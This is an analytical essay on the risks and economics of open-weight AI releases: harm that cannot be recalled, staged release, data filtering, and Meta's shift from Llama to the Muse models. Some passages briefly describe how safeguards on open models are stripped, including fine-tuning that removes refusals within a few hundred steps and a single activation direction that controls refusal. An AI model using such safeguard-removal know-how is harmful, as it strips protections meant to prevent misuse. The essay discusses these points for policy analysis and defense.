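| Assumption | Harm from the hosted model | Harm from the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3.5 | 21 |
| Outside scrutiny of the open model halves the time to discovery | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| The users behind 80 percent of the harm install a fix after half a month | 3.5 | 7 |
| Existing models already allow 90 percent of the harm | 0.35 added | 2.1 added |

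Faster discovery makes little difference here. Even if outsiders found the flaw on the day of release, the open model would cause 18 units of harm. If they found it in half the time, people would have to stop using the flawed copies within two months, on average, for the harm to match the hosted model's.

Fixes can help much more, but only if the people causing the harm install them. The third row might describe a model that invents references, since most of its users want correct ones. Someone who uses a flaw to write scams will not install the fix, so for deliberate misuse the total stays close to 21.

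The last row assumes that people could cause most of the same harm with models they already have. This reduces both totals to a tenth, but the open model still adds six times as much harm as the hosted one. Substitutes therefore reduce the amount of harm to correct, but they don't make an open model easier to correct.

Nobody can measure T reliably, because private copies can't be counted. It probably varies widely between users. On OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, Llama's recorded share of use collapsed within months in 2025. But people were still downloading Galactica in 2026, more than three years after its release. Someone who keeps an old model because it lacks newer safeguards may never give it up.

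### What critics and defenders disagree about

Critics of open release worry most about T, and Casper and colleagues make the best case for taking it seriously. They report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also published thousands of open text models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which their developers say are approaching dangerous levels of capability. If that is right, open models could soon reach those levels too, and nobody could withdraw them.

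Casper and colleagues are not opposed to open models. One of them works at Hugging Face, and they credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations also wants open releases to continue, but with the degree of openness proportionate to how safe developers have shown a model to be. It warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, since people may discover only after a model's release that it was dangerous.

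The best recent defense comes from a developer, Thinking Machines. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) explains why the company released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests. On its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these versions were no more useful than open models already available. Four outside organizations tested Inkling before the release and found nothing that would meaningfully increase the risk. Thinking Machines has an interest in this conclusion, but by testing modified versions it addressed the main objection to relying on refusals.

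Defenders also point out that restraint by one company may achieve little. The Centre for Future Generations gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile released a downloadable update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but Anthropic's caution could not keep models of that general ability from becoming publicly available.

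Another argument for openness is that outsiders find flaws sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that this is more likely with open models, though not guaranteed. For example, researchers with access to open weights found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses a request. That discovery helps developers design better safeguards, but attackers can also use it to remove existing ones. In the calculation above, finding a flaw sooner barely reduces the harm from the model that has it, so outside scrutiny mainly benefits later models.

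Defensive uses could change the result more. If defenders use open copies to prevent harm b each month, the net harm from the open model becomes

(h − b)(d + T)

If b is larger than h, the release does more good than harm, and a longer T increases the net benefit. Thinking Machines mentions the team that won an AI security competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, by fine-tuning a model to find and repair software faults. Meta built its Llama Guard filter from a Llama model. But it is hard to say how often defensive uses outweigh harmful ones, because the same model can find faults for people who want to repair them and for people who want to exploit them.

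Meta's defenders can argue that each Llama model was a modest step. Meta's studies found that even Llama 3.1 405B, the one closest to the frontier, gave attackers no significant help. If each release added little harm, it mattered less that Meta could not take it back.

### When a modest step stops being modest

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose 90 percent of the harm each new open model allows was already possible with the one before. After seven releases, the newest model would allow (10/9)^7, or about 2.1, times as much harm as the models available before the first. Every release would have passed the same test of marginal risk, because each developer compared its model with the previous one.

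*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By August 2025, a release could be only slightly better than its rivals and still give the public answers close to an expert's, at least on a written test.

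A small rise in a model's average score can also hide a large change in what people can do with it. If an attack has five difficult stages and existing models help with four, a model that helps with the fifth could make the attack possible. Tse and colleagues therefore pay special attention to "bottleneck capabilities", those that determine whether someone can carry out a harmful plan. A model may also be more dangerous without being more capable, for instance because it runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines considered this risk when it asked whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

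Tse and colleagues would make testing stricter as an open model approaches the best closed ones, from simple checks for a model far behind them to the most intensive tests and an outside audit for one that overtakes them. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model has other safeguards that prevent some of the harm. By these standards, Llama 2 would probably have needed only light testing, but Llama 3.1 405B would have needed more. Developers should also periodically compare their whole series of releases with the models available in a fixed earlier year, which would reveal a gradual increase that comparisons with the latest rival miss.

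Meta can no longer assume that its open releases are modest steps, since it rated the first Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards. Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open matched leading Chinese open models and sometimes outperformed them, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The more it outperforms them, the less Meta can rely on them as substitutes. A lead in coding does not necessarily mean a lead in biology, but it could matter for hacking.

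### Finding problems before the weights are public

A developer that can't correct a model after releasing its weights can try to find flaws beforehand, for example by releasing the model in stages. Suppose the developer in the calculation above hosts the model before releasing the weights, finds the flaw after three months and fixes it two weeks later. If it then releases only the corrected weights, the total harm from that flaw is 3.5 instead of 21.

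Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Muse Spark followed a similar path, whether or not Meta planned it, since people used hosted versions for six months before Meta released any of its weights.

By hosting a model, a developer learns mainly about the problems that arise when people use it as intended, and little about what they could do by fine-tuning it. Thinking Machines recommends an extra stage in which customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access. The company sells such a service, but the idea is sound, because the developer would see some modified versions while it could still change its plans.

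The developer can also modify the model and test the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI concluded that its modified versions did not reach a high level of risk. Such tests are much more informative than tests of the model's refusals, but they can still miss dangers because attackers can combine several models or edit the weights directly, and they have years to try methods the testers didn't think of.

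Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects an open model better than refusals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defenses added after training. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole area of science. For general behavior, such as willingness to answer harmful requests, it works less well, and one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss had little effect. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a textbook. Filtering out hacking knowledge may be impractical because much of it also helps programmers write secure code. This is a particular problem for Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for coding.

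Researchers have also tried to train refusals that fine-tuning cannot easily remove. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of training steps, but other researchers have usually broken them within a few hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open may therefore do little more than discourage casual misuse.

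### Whether open release can be iterative

A developer can apply lessons from one open model to the next. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports and letting each release inform the next. Meta has done some of this with Llama. For example, it trained Llama 4 to refuse fewer political questions than Llama 3.3, though this did not change existing copies of Llama 3.3.

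Correcting one model's mistakes in the next is a form of iterative deployment. It works as long as the mistakes in each released model are harmless enough to leave uncorrected, as needless refusals clearly are. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a single success could cause enormous harm long before the next model comes out.

For more capable models, the developer can still work iteratively, but only while the model is hosted. During that time it can watch how people use the model, fix what goes wrong and test modified versions for as long as necessary. Releasing the weights ends this process for that model, so the developer should release only a version it is prepared to leave uncorrected.

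## Did Meta's openness depend on being behind?

From 2023 to 2025, Meta released the weights of models that mostly trailed the leaders. In April 2026, when it had nearly caught up, it withheld the weights. One explanation is that openness suits a company that is behind. Few customers will pay for a model that is clearly worse than its rivals, so its developer loses little by giving it away. In return, the developer gains users and free improvements from outsiders, and it puts pressure on its rivals' prices. Once the developer gets close to the frontier, it could sell the model instead, so releasing the weights means giving up more revenue.

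If this is right, public access to Meta's models has depended more on how well they would sell than on how dangerous they are. Meta would also probably open its best models again if it fell behind.

### Gains, lost revenue and harm

On this account, a developer releases a model's weights when

E > R(g) + H

E is the ecosystem gain, which is what the developer gains when outsiders use and improve the model. R is the revenue it gives up, g is the gap between its model and the best one available, and H is the harm it expects to bear itself, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The hypothesis is that R rises as g shrinks, until releasing the model is no longer worthwhile.

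But R also depends on how much the developer could earn by selling access to its models. Suppose it could earn at most m if it had the best model on the market, and a share s of m if it had a gap of g, so R = m × s. With invented values of 3 for E and 1 for H, it releases the weights whenever R is below 2. If m is 1, it releases them even when it is level with the leaders. If m is 20, it releases them only when s is under 10 percent. Being behind therefore matters only to a developer that could earn a lot from its models.

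*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a similar choice between faster growth through outside contributions and immediate revenue from an API. It finds that for-profit organizations are 14 to 18 percent less likely than others to open a model, and that language-model researchers became considerably more active on GitHub after LLaMA's release. That activity doesn't show how much Meta gained from the release. Meta benefited more directly from joint work with Apple, which Zuckerberg credited in October 2026 for how well Muse Spark Open runs on Mac Studio computers, according to ETV Bharat.

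A developer might also close its models to keep valuable customers, whether it is ahead or behind. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) models a developer that expects a rival to appear later and sells to a company building a product. The more the developer discloses, the easier its model is to adapt, but some of what it discloses also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer also gains experience with the first model that would be partly wasted if it switched.

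Openness first falls and then rises as this experience counts for more. If it counts for little, the developer can't keep the customer anyway, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If it counts for more, the developer discloses less to make leaving harder. If it counts for a great deal, the customer is likely to stay, so the developer can lower its fee and disclose more again.

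Xu and colleagues cite Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark as a reason to treat openness as a strategic choice, but their model doesn't test Meta's motives. They hold the quality of the AI models fixed, so their analysis can't show what happens as a developer catches up. They also assume a license fee, which most Llama users never paid.

### What Zuckerberg said about the money

Zuckerberg has not said that Meta was open because it was behind, but his commercial explanations include most of this argument. In April 2024 he said that releasing a model would be a harder choice if the model became more of the product itself. He said in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business model, and in July 2025 that releasing very large models might mainly help competitors.

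By October 2026 Meta was building a business around its models. On 8 September it had launched Muse, an agent that shops and carries out other tasks for users. On an investor call on 21 October, Zuckerberg said Meta was not charging everyone from the start because Muse would be more valuable with many people and businesses on it. "We want to establish this Muse network," he said, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Because Muse is expensive to run, Meta would start earning money from it somewhat sooner than it usually does with new products.

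Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that most people will use Muse for free, businesses will pay fees on purchases made through it, and the most advanced models will require a subscription. This met the condition Zuckerberg named in 2024, because Meta now planned to charge for a service that included the models.

Meta withheld Muse Spark five months before it launched the agent, though, and its chief financial officer expected the AI businesses to start adding revenue only in 2027. If Meta closed Muse Spark to protect revenue, it was mostly revenue it hoped to earn later.

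### Other explanations for the change

Meta's advertising business gave it a reason to be open even at the frontier. Meta uses AI to improve its apps and sell ads, so it benefits when models become cheap, whoever makes them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may see advanced AI as a tool for other goals. This difference explains Meta's openness in the Llama years well, but it can't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed unless its goals had changed.

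Safety could also explain the decision, and Wang has cited security. But Meta's risk ratings alone don't explain why it later opened a version of Muse Spark and not Muse Wonder.

A third possibility is that competitors benefited too much from Llama. The best example in Epoch AI's list of models is a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and published in January 2025. But DeepSeek also published a similar model based on Alibaba's Qwen, so it didn't need Llama, and the public could use the improved Llama too. Meta released Llama 4 less than three months later, so it can't have considered such uses too harmful at that point. In October 2026 it still allowed developers to train smaller models on Muse Spark's outputs. The new license is stricter with large companies that sell access to the model, which suggests Meta worries more about losing customers than about rivals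 learning from its work.

New leaders and higher spending fit the timing better. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice its forecast for 2025. In the third quarter it spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in, compared with a surplus of $10.63 billion a year earlier. Spending this much makes it harder to give away a valuable product. But the same leaders released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so a new attitude to openness can't be the whole explanation.

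Meta may also have expected to gain less from openness than before. Llama's share of new derivative models had fallen sharply since 2024. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. If outside developers were improving Qwen instead of Llama, E had shrunk for Meta. But releasing a strong Muse Spark openly might have won some of those developers back, so Meta's lost popularity was also a reason for openness.

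### How far behind Meta was at each release

The gaps below are rounded and all come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That edition does not include the later Muse models, and its scores are not comparable with those from other editions or indexes.

| Meta's model | Best model available | Gap in points | Stronger Meta model at the time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | GPT-4 | 13 | None announced | Released |
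| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | None released | Released |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | None announced | Released |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | Behemoth, unfinished | Released |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | None announced | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Not scored | Not scored | Muse Spark | Released |
| Muse Wonder Full, 12 October 2026 | Not scored | Not scored | None announced | Withheld |
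| Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | Not scored | Not scored | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Released |

Llama 2 and Llama 4 fit the hypothesis, since both were far behind and Meta released them openly. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit, because Meta released it openly when it was 1 point behind the best model, but kept Muse Spark closed when it was 3 points behind. The gap alone can't explain both decisions, because if 3 points was close enough to justify closing Muse Spark, 1 point would also have justified closing the 405B model.

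Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the 405B model may not have been the closer of the two. It looks much weaker on another benchmark, WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the model only matched GPT-4 there, more than a year later, and that Anthropic's models had advanced significantly by then. On that measure, Meta was still behind when it released the 405B model, as the hypothesis predicts.

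But WeirdML is a single benchmark, and Meta's decision depended on how good it believed the model was. Meta advertised the 405B model as frontier-level and published figures showing it close to its rivals. Even if those figures overstated the model's performance, Meta thought it was near the frontier and still released it.

Behemoth is a smaller problem for the hypothesis. Meta never released it, even though it reportedly performed badly and Meta would therefore have lost little revenue by doing so. But a disappointing model with nearly 2 trillion parameters would also have attracted few users, so Meta could have expected to gain little from releasing it.

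### How long a model stays better than the open ones

A developer loses less by releasing a model if others will soon offer an equally good one for free. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months.

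The four-month figure favors open models, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good. When Epoch requires a strictly higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch also warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practice on, and closed developers don't always release their best models. A comparison of public and private benchmarks in *how far behind are open models* suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

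These estimates give a rough idea of what Meta gave up with each release. If open models trail the frontier by L months and Meta's model trails it by b months, Meta has about

L − b

months before somebody else offers an equal model for free. Llama 3.1 405B came out one month after the first model in Epoch's table with a higher score. With a three-month lag, Meta could have expected to stay ahead of other open models for about two months. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did reach a slightly higher score, with about a fifth as many parameters, just under two months later.

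Muse Spark was about two months behind the leading models, since two models released on 5 February 2026 had already scored slightly higher. If open models lag the leaders by four to six months, Meta could expect one to match Muse Spark two to four months after its release. Doubling the four-month lag to eight, to allow for private tests, makes the wait six months.

Meta therefore stood to lose a similar amount of time in both cases, or somewhat more with Muse Spark. It released the 405B model immediately but waited six months to open a version of Muse Spark. By October, even the estimated six months had passed. The estimate doesn't strictly apply to Muse Spark Open, which was an improved version. But Meta claimed only that it rivaled the best Chinese open models and sometimes beat them, so anyone unwilling to pay for Muse Spark could already download something comparable.

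### What survives of the hypothesis

Being behind the frontier was probably one reason Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 4, but it can't account for the release of the 405B model. A better explanation for Meta's openness is that it had little to sell until 2026. In the comparison above, m was small, so Meta could release a model whatever the gap. Once Meta planned to earn money from its models, their quality began to affect how much a release would cost. This explanation combines the commercial and advertising hypotheses. The higher spending also gave Meta another reason to look for new revenue.

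Safety remains a serious alternative explanation for why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights. The model arrived at the same time as Meta's new business plans and the first high risk rating Meta is known to have given one of its models. Either would have been enough reason to withhold the weights, and Meta hasn't said how much each counted.

Since 2026 Meta has released the weights only of models weaker than its best. By the time it published Muse Spark's weights, it had a stronger model to sell. Customers who wanted that model still had to pay for it, so the release put less of Meta's revenue at risk than it would have a week earlier. OpenAI similarly keeps its flagship models closed and offers gpt-oss for download.

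The pattern may be partly accidental. In August, two months before it announced Muse Wonder, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Muse Spark was then presumably its best model, so Meta would have opened its flagship if it had kept to that schedule. It may have delayed the release until it had something better to sell, or it may have needed the time for the extra safety training. The pattern also rests on only two open releases. A safety policy would produce much the same pattern, because a company's second-best model is usually less dangerous than its best.

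Muse Ember, announced on 9 November 2026, shows that Meta doesn't always open the models below its best. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), it is the smallest Muse model and handles repetitive work such as extracting data from documents. Meta sells it through its API for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Mint mentions no release of the weights. Meta seems unlikely to have withheld them because of danger, since it has already opened the much larger Muse Spark. However, it trained Ember with the help of Muse Wonder Full and may have judged its risks differently.

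A commercial reason for keeping Ember's weights private is easier to see. If the weights were public, any hosting company could sell the same model, and Meta would have to compete on price alone. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes opening a model as a way into markets where customers care about price. Meta entered such a market with Ember by charging very little, while keeping control of the model.

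### The release that would decide it

The best test would be a new Meta flagship that is clearly behind the closed frontier, for instance by the 8 points that separated open models from it in early 2026. If openness depends on being behind, Meta should release the flagship's weights at launch, as it did with Llama 4. If Meta now opens only models below its own best, it should keep the flagship closed until it has a stronger one to sell.

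Separating commercial motives from safety concerns would also require the model to be rated moderate risk or lower before safeguards. Meta could hardly cite safety as its reason for keeping such a model closed. A model that meets both conditions may never exist, because even a flagship several months behind its rivals will probably be more capable than the first Muse Spark, which Meta already rated as high risk.

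An easier test will come when Meta replaces Muse Wonder. If Meta then publishes Wonder's weights, it will have opened a model below its best three times instead of two. If Wonder stays closed, safety and revenue will both remain possible reasons. If Meta released a flagship as good as the best closed models and published its weights the same day, that would rule out both commercial explanations.
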